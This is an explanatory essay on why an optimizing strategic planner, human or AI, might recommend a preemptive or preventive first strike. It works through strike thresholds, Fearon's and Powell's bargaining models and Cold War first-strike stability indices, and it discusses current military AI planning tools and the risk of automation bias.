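# Why an optimizing strategic planner might strike first: preemptive and preventive war incentives

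## What are preemptive and preventive attacks, and what is an optimizing planner?

A state that fears a rival can wait and defend itself if the rival attacks, or it can attack first. Strategists divide the defensive reasons for attacking first into two kinds. A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes the rival is about to attack. It launches a preventive attack because it expects the rival to grow stronger, though no attack by the rival is imminent. In *Striking First*, the political scientist Richard Betts (2003) discusses both alongside the more familiar strategies of predatory attack and defending only after being attacked.

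The distinction matters for any method of choosing between military options, because a method with no hostile aim can still select a first strike. Any one of three conditions can be enough: striking first is an advantage in itself, the rival is getting stronger, or the method assumes the worst about the rival's intentions.

### Imminence and motive

Two tests distinguish preemptive and preventive attacks. The first is whether the rival is about to attack. The second is whether the attacker fears the attack itself or its own decline relative to the rival.

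Jack Levy, a political scientist who has written on preventive war since the 1980s, distinguishes preemption from prevention. In Levy's account, a government preempts when it thinks an attack is imminent and wants the advantages of moving first, while it attacks preventively to forestall a bad shift in relative power. He also says that a preempting government does not want a war but feels it has no choice, whereas a government that attacks preventively wants one soon because it would rather fight now than risk fighting later on worse terms.

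Israel's attack on Egypt on June 5, 1967, after Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran, is the usual example of preemption. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq was not preparing to attack but Israel feared it might build a nuclear bomb years later.

Neither example fits its category neatly. In 1967 Israel had called up its reservists to match Arab numbers, and Betts points out that it could not keep them out of the civilian workforce for long without risking economic collapse. Its position was getting worse by the week, which is a preventive reason to strike in a preemptive case, and some writers do call that war preventive. The Osirak strike also shows why motive is hard to use as a test, since a preventive attacker usually fears an attack too, but a later one by a stronger enemy. Imminence is easier to test because it has some observable signs, such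 as troops moving up to a border.

Both definitions depend on what the attacker believes. A state that mistakes an exercise for an invasion force and attacks it has still preempted. Betts regards this as the normal difficulty with preemption, since a rival may mobilize out of fear and an observer can rarely be sure why. Even so, Betts judges preemption much more leniently than prevention, because mobilized forces are some evidence that war is coming. The case for preventive war rests on a much bolder claim, that war is bound to come at some point in the more distant future, and governments almost never know that. Conflicts often cool, and enemies sometimes become allies, while the harm from starting a war is certain. Betts therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to strike first, and finds preventive war "almost always a bad choice", though it is much more common than preemptive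 war.

Governments prefer to call their attacks preemptive because the word is more respectable than "preventive." The George W. Bush administration presented the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemption, a usage that Betts calls sloppy or disingenuous. Israeli officials described their June 2025 attack on Iran as preemptive, but its purpose was to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, which makes it preventive. The United States and Israel again spoke of preemption when they attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The Trump administration gave several reasons for that war. It cited an imminent Iranian threat, which would make the attack preemptive if the threat was real, and the need to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, which is a preventive aim. It also said it wanted to forestall Iranian retaliation against American bases after an Israeli attack that Washington expected. This last reason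 fits the definition of preemption oddly, because the Iranian attack would have been a response to a first strike by an American ally.

Under international law, whether a state may strike first depends largely on whether it faces an imminent attack. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take those words literally, so that a state must be attacked before it can use force. Most also accept self-defense against an imminent attack. Their standard goes back to the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that supplied rebels in Canada until Canadian militiamen burned it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote afterwards that such an act required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment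 of deliberation". The Nuremberg judges rejected Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway in 1940 to preempt an Allied landing, because no landing was imminent. Preventive war fails this standard by definition, and the majority view is that it is illegal unless the UN Security Council authorizes it. It is less clear how much the law restrains governments. Betts knows of no case in which a government decided that it needed a war but held back because international law forbade it.

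### The parts of an optimizing planner

An optimizing planner is a person, a staff or an AI system that scores the available courses of action against an objective and recommends the one with the best score. The term applies only if the recommendation actually comes from comparing scores. Such a planner has four parts.

The objective assigns a value to each possible outcome. It can be as modest as "keep our own losses low". Anything its designer leaves out has no effect on the score. If the objective covers only the planner's own side, a surprise attack on a harmless neighbor scores no worse on moral grounds than one on an aggressor. Likewise, the law affects the recommendation only if somebody has added a penalty for illegality or removed illegal options beforehand.

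The model of the adversary describes what the rival might do and, if the planner uses probabilities, how likely each possibility is. It incorporates intelligence reports, including any errors in them. If the model omits the possibility that a rival might mobilize out of fear, the planner will treat every mobilization as a sign of attack.

The planner can choose only from its list of actions, so if the list contains only military options, it will never recommend negotiating.

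That leaves the decision rule, which is needed because each action can lead to several outcomes, depending on the rival, and the planner has to boil them down to one score. Three rules matter for the argument about striking first:

- An expected-value planner multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total.
- A worst-case planner, also called a maximin planner, ignores probabilities and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad.
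- A minimax-regret planner works out how far each action would fall short of the best available one in each possible situation, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

The expected-value rule requires the probability that this particular rival will attack, which is hard to estimate. The other two rules don't require it, which is a large part of their appeal when intelligence is poor. Two planners can agree about the objective, the adversary and the options and still recommend opposite actions because they use different rules.

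### AI systems in military planning

Software that does part of this job is already in use. One American example is Thunderforge, a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach office to Silicon Valley. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported that in March 2025 the unit picked Scale AI to build a prototype with Anduril and Microsoft, starting at the US military commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The design uses several AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to criticize a war plan from the standpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses that the human planners missed, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. The Indo-Pacific command tried some of this in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, when the project was still at an early stage.

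Most news of Thunderforge's current state comes from Scale AI's own marketing. A sponsored page, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, advertises results from both commands. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary from October, says the agents are deployed across the two commands and that an unnamed outside research organization ran the test behind the advertised speedup. Planning teams using the software finished their mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, and their work was at least as good. The test's measures of speed and quality don't show which options the agents tend to favor.

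COA-GPT, an experimental US Army tool, comes closer to the definition of an optimizing planner. It generates and compares courses of action (COAs). Officers can tell the system what they want by drawing on a shared map. The Army took it to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The Army hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to its *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026).

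People make these decisions, at least officially. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, is building a system called Agent Network, whose agents scan intelligence and turn it into options within seconds. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the system does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the 2026 campaign against Iran, said of the AI tools used in that war that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Cooper's command used Anthropic's model Claude, through a Palantir platform called Maven Smart System,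 to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The AI was helping to choose targets in a war that President Trump had already ordered.

It is less clear whether human control will stay this firm. Kane and Chaudhry worry about automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's recommendation, and they think that fluent text with precise coordinates and a ranked list of targets encourages it. They also report that the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, including Agent Network. An officer who has the final say but little time, and no tested sense of when the software goes wrong, may approve whatever it ranks first. So it matters what this kind of planner would rank first, and why.

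### A running example

Suppose a planner serves one state and faces one rival. Its possible actions are to strike now or wait. In its model of the adversary, the rival either is about to attack or has no plan to, and it is uncertain which.

The objective assigns a value of 80 to peace, 50 to a war that the planner's side starts, and 20 to a war in which the rival strikes first. The units are arbitrary, and higher values are better.

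| | Rival is about to attack | Rival has no plan to attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Strike now** | 50 | 50 |
| **Wait** | 20 | 80 |

Striking yields 50 in both columns because the planner's strike lands before the rival's could, so the same war follows whatever the rival intended. A planner that has struck therefore cannot tell from the result whether it needed to. Waiting is a gamble that yields either the best or the worst payoff in the table, depending on what the rival does.

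The planner in this example wants only security, in the sense that it prefers peace to either kind of war and would wait if it knew that the rival was harmless. If it strikes, it does so only because the rival might otherwise strike first.

The table greatly simplifies the decision. In it, the rival's strength stays fixed, so the example describes a decision about preemption; a preventive version would need a later period in which war goes worse for the planner's side. The rival's intentions also don't react to anything the planner does, although in a real crisis they surely would. The table omits middle courses, such as dispersing forces so that a first strike does less damage.

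An expected-value planner also needs the probability that the rival is about to attack, which the table does not give. The three values determine the strike threshold, the probability above which striking scores better than waiting. A worst-case planner does not use this probability.

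## When does a first-strike advantage make attacking the better bet?

### The strike threshold

In the running example, striking now is worth 50 either way. If $p$ is the probability that the rival is about to attack, waiting is worth $20p+80(1-p)$ on average, or $80-60p$. The two options score the same at $p=0.5$, so an expected-value planner waits below that and strikes above it. For any other values:

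$$\text{strike threshold}=\frac{\text{peace}-\text{striking first}}{\text{peace}-\text{being struck first}}$$

The top of the fraction is what the planner loses by starting a war that the rival would not have started (30 in the example). The bottom is what it loses if it waits and the rival attacks (60). The difference, also 30 here, is the first-strike advantage, which is how much better off the planner is striking first than being struck first. If the advantage were zero, the threshold would be 1, and the planner would gain nothing by striking even if it were sure the rival would attack.

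If a new weapon raises the value of striking first from 50 to 65, the numerator falls to 15, the denominator stays at 60, and the threshold drops to 0.25. A planner that estimates a 30 percent risk of attack would have waited before but will now strike, even though its goals and its view of its rival haven't changed.

Other changes can lower the threshold. If the planner's own forces become easier to destroy, so that being struck first is worth −10, the threshold is 30/90, or about 0.33. Fallout shelters might instead add 10 to the value of both striking first and being struck first. The first-strike advantage would stay at 30, but the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 because war would be less bad compared with peace.

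Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, which did research largely for the US Air Force, derived the same threshold for nuclear war and called it the "critical risk". *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960) applied it to a Soviet government deciding whether to launch an all-out attack. Even if that government much preferred peace to launching a surprise attack, it might still attack if it thought an American attack was likely enough.

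Ellsberg also used the formula to show how a weapon meant to deter an attack could encourage one. One proposal at the time was to put American intermediate-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would add little to American retaliation, since the Soviets could destroy them without warning, but they would make an American first strike much more damaging. The Soviet threshold for striking first would fall because being struck first would be much worse, and the American threshold would fall because striking first would be worth more to Washington.

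Ellsberg did not think the formula could settle such questions, and called it at most "a machine for asking useful questions". American estimates of Soviet values might be wrong, the values might change quickly in a crisis, and somebody might act on impulse or without orders. So Ellsberg also looked at how much better waiting scored than striking. In the running example, waiting leads by 24 points when the risk of attack is 10 percent and by only 6 when it is 40 percent. Waiting is the better choice at both levels of risk, but at 40 percent a small mistake in the estimates would reverse the result.

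### When no peaceful settlement is safe

The threshold is based on a fixed value of peace, but a state that fears an attack can raise that value for its rival by offering a better deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, worked out when a first-strike advantage is so large that no deal would make both sides prefer peace to attacking first.

Two states, A and B, divide something worth 1. A gets a share $x$ and B gets the rest. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A wins with probability $p_f$ if it strikes first and $p_s$ if B does, and the war costs them $c_A$ and $c_B$. A surprise attack is therefore worth $p_f-c_A$ to A, which will keep the peace only if its share is at least that large. A surprise attack by B is worth $1-p_s-c_B$ to B, which will keep the peace only if A's share is no more than $p_s+c_B$. A settlement that satisfies both exists only if

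$$p_f-p_s\le c_A+c_B$$

In words, the improvement in A's odds from striking first must be no greater than the combined costs of war. Here are three cases in which war costs each side 0.15:

| A's odds if it strikes first | A's odds if B strikes first | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
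| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |

War in the last case is still wasteful. An even split would give each side 0.5, while each could expect only 0.35 if both attacked at once with even odds. But either side could expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, and neither can trust the other not to launch one. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A sheriff could enforce a truce. Without one, the prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because the victim may not survive to retaliate.

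In this extreme version of the incentive to strike first, at least one side does better by attacking than by keeping the peace, whatever the split. That side's strike threshold is below zero, so it attacks even if it knows its rival is harmless. The planner in the running example would reach that point only if it valued striking first at more than 80.

Fearon doubts that this happens much. The leaders of 1914 greatly exaggerated the advantage of attacking first, but even they didn't reason that one side was bound to attack whatever diplomacy achieved. That would have been an odd conclusion, since they had been at peace with the same military technology until that July. They began to worry about the advantage of moving first only late in the crisis, and they still had to weigh it against the political harm of being the aggressor. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page on the same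 model, also says that the advantage rarely outweighs the costs of war. The argument from long peace is good for familiar weapons but weaker for new ones, because years of peace under the old technology are no evidence about what a sudden change would do.

Smaller advantages matter more often. In the second row of the table, peace is still possible, but the range is a third as wide as in the first. Suppose the two sides can only share the prize evenly, because of politics or because it can't be divided any other way. Both would accept half in the first row, but in the second A would rather attack. Or suppose A misjudges how much B dreads war and demands 0.7. B would accept that in the first row but fight in the second. Fearon thinks something like this happened in 1914, when the perceived advantage of striking first left so little room for a settlement that a few costly signals of resolve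 were enough to commit both sides to war.

Whether a first-strike advantage makes attacking the better bet depends on the kind of advantage. Fearon's commitment problem, in which the sides can't trust each other to keep a deal that would benefit both, arises only when attacking first improves the odds of winning. If attacking only reduces a state's losses compared with defending, the range of deals both sides prefer to war narrows, but the commitment problem doesn't arise. If offensive weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, states that care mostly about survival may find war less attractive, which widens the range.

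*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, the states fare worst when the offensive advantage is intermediate, because they must pay for large forces to deter each other and their wars are long and destructive. When the advantage is very high, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker. This finding concerns the total burden of arming and war, so it gives a planner no reason to hold back from attacking.

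### The first-strike stability index

Military analysts were calculating these incentives long before AI systems could. *Stability*, an American paper written in October 1958, contains a mathematical model of a surprise missile attack and the retaliation to it. The best-known later version is by Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at RAND, who set it out with his colleague David Thaler in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989).

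Kent's starting point was a complaint about the standard theory of deterrence, which he recalls in his RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008). The theory compared what a nuclear attack would cost the Soviet Union with what peace would cost it, namely nothing, and concluded that the Soviets would not attack. Kent thought that leaders in a crisis would make a different comparison, between striking first and waiting to be struck. Both sides would be making it at once, and each would know that the other was. He defined the cost of a nuclear war to one side as

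$$C=D_{\text{self}}+0.3\,(1-D_{\text{other}})$$

where $D$ is the fraction of a country's "value" that the war destroys. Value includes the population, war industry, national leadership and forces for fighting abroad. The second term counts the damage that a side fails to inflict on its enemy. Kent weighted it at 0.3 because he assumed that governments care more about limiting their own losses.

Analysts calculate this cost for a side when it strikes first ($C_1$) and when it strikes second ($C_2$). The ratio $C_1/C_2$ is a common index of stability. Suppose two rivals both have vulnerable weapons. If one strikes first, it loses 40 percent of its value and destroys 90 percent of the other's, at a cost of 0.43. If it strikes second, it loses 90 percent and destroys 40 percent, at a cost of 1.08. The ratio is about 0.4. If both sides' weapons would mostly survive an attack, the side striking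 first might lose 85 percent and the side striking second 90 percent. The costs are then 0.88 and 0.945, and the ratio is 0.93, so it hardly matters who strikes first.

The ratio is the same as the strike threshold. Kent assumed that peace involves no loss and that the expected loss from waiting is $C_2$ multiplied by the probability of being attacked. Striking first, with a loss of $C_1$, is then better whenever that probability exceeds $C_1/C_2$. In the running example, the losses relative to peace are 30 and 60, which gives the same threshold of 0.5 as before. The vulnerable country in the nuclear case has a threshold of 0.4, so at a 41 percent chance of attack, its expected loss is smaller if it starts a war that will destroy 40 percent of the country.

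Kent had to simulate the attack to get the damage figures. The side striking first starts with the most rewarding targets, which are submarines in port and bombers on the ground, and then attacks missiles in hardened silos. At some point it does better to keep its remaining weapons or use them on the enemy's cities and industry. The victim can retaliate with whatever weapons it has left.

The advantage of striking first depends heavily on how many warheads each missile carries. In *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, a Los Alamos nuclear laboratory paper, Canavan (1997) assumed that each side had 1,000 missiles and that each warhead had a 60 percent chance of destroying the missile it was aimed at. The index was about 0.6 with three warheads per missile and about 1 with one. Two warheads aimed at the same silo have an 84 percent chance of destroying the missile inside, so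 an attacker who uses two warheads eliminates about 2.5 on average if that missile carries three, but fewer than one if it carries only one.

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) used this kind of measure and found no undue instability between the Cold War superpowers. It also found that cutting the number of weapons could reduce stability unless the two sides based the remaining ones more safely. Canavan's model gives more favorable results for very deep cuts. At 100 missiles a side, the index for three-warhead missiles came within about 10 percent of the index for single-warhead missiles.

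In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) again judged stability robust but concluded that nationwide missile defenses would generally erode it. A defense too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike and are launched in retaliation, which makes striking first safer.

Kent meant the index to cover only the structure and posture of the forces. He left out stress, bad information and misread intentions, which he considered important but impossible to quantify. Davis (1989), also at RAND, thought analysts could at least study these factors. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* uses computer models of how leaders reason in a crisis.

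Canavan acknowledges that the formula is arbitrary. It adds harms that fall on different countries, and there is no set rule for choosing the weights or for adding the harms rather than multiplying them. The choice of weight made little difference in the three-warhead case, but the choice of index mattered more. Some Russian analysts used $C_2$ alone, and their results disagreed strongly with the American ones.

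Chrzanowski, who did similar work at the Livermore nuclear laboratory, thought the detailed results mattered less than one rather obvious lesson, the importance of weapons that can survive an attack (*Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, 1991). Chrzanowski also explains why governments don't simply build for stability. A country that wants to limit the damage it suffers in a war would like to be able to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons, but too much of that ability makes striking first attractive. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Thomas Schelling, the economist who did much to develop the concept of strategic stability, finds tensions and even contradictions in describing American nuclear strategy as a pursuit of stability. This fits the experience of Kent, who recalls that few people in arms control shared his view that its main purpose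 should be to make nuclear war less likely.

### What raises the advantage today

The oldest source of first-strike advantage is a force that its owner must use or lose, such as bombers parked on a runway. Its vulnerability lowers both sides' threshold for attacking, because the owner has more to lose by waiting and the rival has more to gain by striking.

This danger is easy to overrate. In 1976 an outside panel known as Team B reviewed American intelligence on the Soviet Union, and its conclusions influenced later official estimates of Soviet intentions. An influential group of experts and politicians argued that Soviet modernization showed Moscow was seeking a first-strike capability. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, finds that the fear was overblown. The outcome of a Soviet attack would have been highly uncertain, and American forces could still have retaliated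 on a formidable scale. A planner that relied on the alarming estimates would have set its threshold for striking first too low.

Better tracking of hidden weapons could make today's safest forces vulnerable. Missile submarines and mobile launchers survive mainly because nobody knows where they are. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises the possibility of a "transparent ocean", in which submarines can no longer hide, and of AI systems that pinpoint every mobile launcher. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a state with that knowledge could attack with much less fear of retaliation. Its rivals would have to assume this and respond by moving closer to hair-trigger alert and taking even ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

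These are forecasts, and they understate the difficulty of the attacker's task, which is to find nearly everything at the same time. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of locating each one independently, the chance of finding all ten is about 35 percent. Missing even one could be catastrophic, since a single American Trident submarine of the 1980s carried 24 missiles with up to eight warheads each. Chrzanowski expected in 1991 that some submarines and mobile missiles would always escape detection if the Soviets invested in protecting them. AI has changed a great deal since then, but the side hiding its weapons can use it too. A partial improvement in tracking still matters because it reduces the expected retaliation and so lowers the threshold for attacking, even if it never makes an attack safe.

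Dependence on computer networks has a similar effect on conventional forces. Schneider (2019), in *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions*, argues that the digital technology that makes a military powerful can also make war more likely when the military depends heavily on it and an adversary can exploit its weaknesses. An army that finds its targets by satellite and passes them along data links loses much of its power if an enemy disables the satellites or the links. In an earlier version for the think tank CNAS (2016), Schneider warned that the United States might have to choose between absorbing a crippling first strike and striking first to preserve its digital capabilities.

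In the running example, such a network might raise the value of striking first from 50 to 65 and lower the value of being struck first from 20 to 5. The threshold would fall to 15/75, or 0.2, compared with 0.25 for the better weapon alone. Chrzanowski warned of the same problem in nuclear forces. If retaliation came to rely on a few critical intelligence and data centers, he wrote, "a first-strike instability of a new sort could arise". AI planning and targeting tools add to this dependence because they need the same data and connections.

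It is less certain that an attack on networks would start a war. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that the effect of cyber capabilities depends on the geopolitical situation, and that optimists and pessimists are each partly right. An attacker also can't easily test a cyber weapon on the network it is meant to disable, so the attacker may not know how large its advantage is. An expected-value planner should therefore discount the value of striking first, which again raises the threshold for attacking.

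A conventional or cyber attack could also be more tempting than a nuclear one because the attacker might expect, perhaps wrongly, to escape full-scale retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes this point about a state trying to stop a rival from developing superintelligent AI. That attack would be preventive in the terms used here, but the same expectation would raise the value of striking first in any crisis.

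A third major nuclear power complicates the calculation. Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that any two of three equal powers could together achieve first-strike superiority over the third. Best and Bracken's *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* (1995) had already extended the calculations to every possible coalition of nuclear states. Peters wants the United States to give up mutual vulnerability and proposes missile defense as part of the solution. This is in tension with Kent and Thaler's finding that nationwide defenses usually weaken stability, although they studied only two powers. The coalition threat also depends on two governments being able to plan a nuclear attack together in secret and trust each other to carry it out.

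Finally, newer weapons leave less time to find out what is happening. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the argument that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater drones shorten response time so much that a first strike on a country's command system is more likely to succeed. Some strategists therefore want to automate retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that military AI will further cut decision time in a crisis, and says governments might delegate nuclear launch decisions to it.

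The threshold formula leaves out the value of time. The two-action table treats waiting as a single gamble, but in a real crisis a government that waits an hour may learn that the alarm was false, and it can still strike afterwards if the alarm was real. Weapons that arrive within minutes remove most of that benefit. The same paper cites the strategist Kenneth Payne on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when officials had days to think. Payne thinks an AI system programmed to assume rational actors might have made mistakes that the American and Soviet officials avoided.

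## Why attack a rival who is not about to attack?

A planner can prefer war even when it is certain that no attack is coming, because waiting may lead to a worse peace. In the running example, peace is worth 80. Suppose the rival's economy and army are growing quickly, and the planner expects it to use its new strength to demand territory or trade concessions. If that lowers the value of peace to 55, the strike threshold falls from 0.5 to 5/35, or about 0.14, so a 15 percent chance of attack is enough to make striking the better choice.

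If the value of peace falls to 45, less than the 50 that a first strike is worth, the threshold is below zero and the planner strikes even if it is sure the rival will never attack. The planner at first preferred peace to any war, and it strikes now only because it expects peace to be worth less than before.

Strategists use the term "window" for a period when a state can fight on better terms than it expects to have later. The example probably understates the pressure to strike before a window closes, because it keeps the value of being struck first at 20 even though a stronger rival would do more damage.

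Peace can lose value even when the rival is not getting stronger. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a state has to keep paying for the forces that deter an attack. If those payments reduce the value of peace by 35 points, it is again worth 45. A war that might remove the threat for good can then look better than deterring it forever.

### Why a deal does not always prevent it

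Since war is wasteful, both sides could gain from a deal in which the rising state promised to keep its demands modest. But the rising state would have to honor that promise after becoming strong enough to break it. This is the commitment problem again, and Fearon argues that preventive war between rational states depends on it.

A two-period model is enough to show how the incentive for preventive war works. In each period, the two sides divide a prize worth 1. The declining side would win a war with probability $p_H$ in the first period and $p_L$ in the second. The winner of a war in the first period takes both prizes. A war in either period reduces each side's payoff by $c$. The rising side makes an offer in each period, and the declining side accepts it or fights.

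The model is easiest to solve from the end. In the second period, the rising side offers just enough to avoid a war, which is $p_L-c$. In the first period, the most it can offer is the whole prize. Waiting is therefore worth at most $1+p_L-c$ to the declining side, while fighting at once is worth $2p_H-c$. The cost of war cancels out, and the declining side fights if

$$2p_H-p_L>1$$

Here are two cases in which war costs each side 0.2:

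| Chance of winning now | Chance of winning later | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | War |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Peace |

In this model, the declining side fights if its rival's chance of winning is about to more than double. The rival's chance rises from 20 percent to 70 percent in the first case, but only to 30 percent in the second. A state whose own chance is already 50 percent or lower never fights, because its rival's chance can't more than double.

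In the first case, both sides would prefer a deal to war. If the declining side received 0.75 in each period, it would have 1.5 in total instead of 1.4, and the rising side would have 0.5 instead of 0.2. But in the second period the rising side could offer only 0.1, and the declining side would have to accept. The declining side can foresee this, and even if it received the whole prize in the first period, its total would be 1.1, which is less than the 1.4 it would get from war.

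Better information would not help, because the two sides already agree about who would win and understand each other's motives. Fearon also stresses that the declining state in this model attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it fears a later attack. The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting in the second period rather than accepting worse terms, the rising state would have to offer more, and there would be no reason to fight in the first. It cannot, because once the second period arrives, accepting 0.1 is no worse than fighting.

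Fearon applies the argument to 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that this logic produced the war by itself, since Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the logic did make Berlin much more willing to risk war.

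Powell generalizes the result to states that bargain indefinitely. A deal fails when one side's prospects in war will improve in the next period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is everything there is to divide minus what each side could secure by fighting. Suppose that war destroys a fraction $d$ of the prize for good, and that the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall by $\Delta$. If that state is patient enough, it fights when

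$$\Delta(1-d)>d$$

If war would destroy 10 percent of the prize, a fall of more than about 11 percentage points is enough to cause war. If war would destroy 20 percent, the fall must exceed 25 points, and if it would destroy half, no fall is large enough.

Powell shows that the same mechanism explains preemptive attacks. A state that decides to negotiate leaves the advantage of striking first to its rival, which is a sudden shift in power even though neither side's forces have grown. Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly, Fearon writes, because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more. In Powell's version of that problem, concessions lead to war only if one of them causes a large, abrupt shift in the military balance, as the loss of a vital mountain pass might.

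### Which shifts lead to war

Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they persist, sometimes only after a delay. Powell's formula misses these cases because it compares the cost of war with the shift in a single period.

Suppose a state's odds of winning a war will fall from 0.8 to 0.3 in five yearly steps, and that war would destroy 20 percent of the prize. No single step comes near 25 points. But fighting at once would give the state 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent of the original prize, in every future year. After the decline, its rival will insist on at least 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent, leaving the state at most 44 percent. Five years of generous concessions from the rival can't make up for that loss if the planner values the distant future as much as the present. They could if the planner gives each year only four fifths of the weight of the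 year before.

The rising side can also make itself less threatening by giving up some of its means to fight. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) adds this option to a two-period model like the one above and finds that war never occurs, however large or rapid the shift would have been. In the first case in the table, the rising side would have to give up enough weapons to keep the declining side's later odds of winning at 0.6. The rising side would then end up with 0.6 in total, compared with 0.2 from a war.

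States do bargain in this way. Chadefaux's examples include the Cuban missile crisis, which the superpowers settled by negotiating over the missiles themselves, and the withdrawal of Indian and Pakistani troops from their border in 2002. France also pulled its troops back 10 kilometers from the German border on July 30, 1914, but within days the two countries were at war. Chadefaux shows that such bargaining can fail because of third parties or domestic politics, or because one side values the future more than the other does. Bargaining is also harder when the source of power is valuable for other reasons, as an industry or a province usually is.

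A deal to avoid war is particularly hard to reach when a state is developing a new weapon. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) assumes that states often can't monitor each other's research well enough to enforce a ban. Having the rising state compensate its rival with territory or other resources doesn't work well either. Once the rising state has the weapon, its rival can no longer threaten war to make it pay. If the rising state pays beforehand, the weapon will still shift the balance of power when it arrives.

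Most models of preventive war treat shifts in power as outside the two states' control, as economic growth might be. But growth rarely shifts power fast enough to motivate a preventive war. Kocher notes in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* that Japan and West Germany grew quickly in the 1980s without alarming the United States, because neither built a military to match. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would have transformed its position.

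In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) show that peace prevails when a rival can see every decision to arm. Weapons programs take years to produce results, so the rival has time to attack before one succeeds, and the threat of that attack deters a state from starting one. The shift in power never begins, so the commitment problem doesn't cause a war.

Take the numbers from the first case, and suppose that the rising side's odds improve only if it arms and that arming is free. Over the two periods, it gets 0.6 if it stays unarmed, 0.2 if it arms openly and the other side attacks, and 1.1 if it arms secretly and succeeds. Since arming openly provokes an attack, the rising side would do better to stay unarmed. But a secret program is worth trying as long as the chance of being caught and attacked is below about 56 percent.

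A rival that understands this temptation may attack without conclusive evidence of a weapons program, so it will sometimes attack a state that has none. According to Kocher, Debs and Monteiro explain the 2003 invasion of Iraq this way. The political scientist David Lake objected that there was little uncertainty, because everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. His objection to the word "uncertainty" is fair, but it weakens the mechanism less. If Iraq had been able to prove that it had no program, neither doubt nor mistaken certainty would have been a reason to attack.

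Bas and Coe study a different uncertainty, in which everyone knows that a program exists but not when it will succeed. War is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. In the two-period model, if a breakthrough would cut the declining side's chance of winning a war from 0.8 to 0.3, and the chance would otherwise stay at 0.8, the declining side fights when it thinks a breakthrough is more than 40 percent likely. If it correctly puts the likelihood at 50 percent, half of its preventive wars will be against rivals that would have failed anyway. A state can also make the opposite mistake and wait while its rival succeeds. Bas and Coe think that the Truman administration waited while the Soviet Union worked on its atomic bomb partly because it expected the work to take much longer than it did.

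Bas and Coe's model also qualifies Fearon's claim about what declining states fear. In their model, a preventive attack is more likely when states expect a later war anyway. Earlier models did not produce this result because they assumed that every future shift would favor the same side. New weapons can favor first one state and then the other, so a planner can have reason to strike because it expects a bad peace or because it expects a later war.

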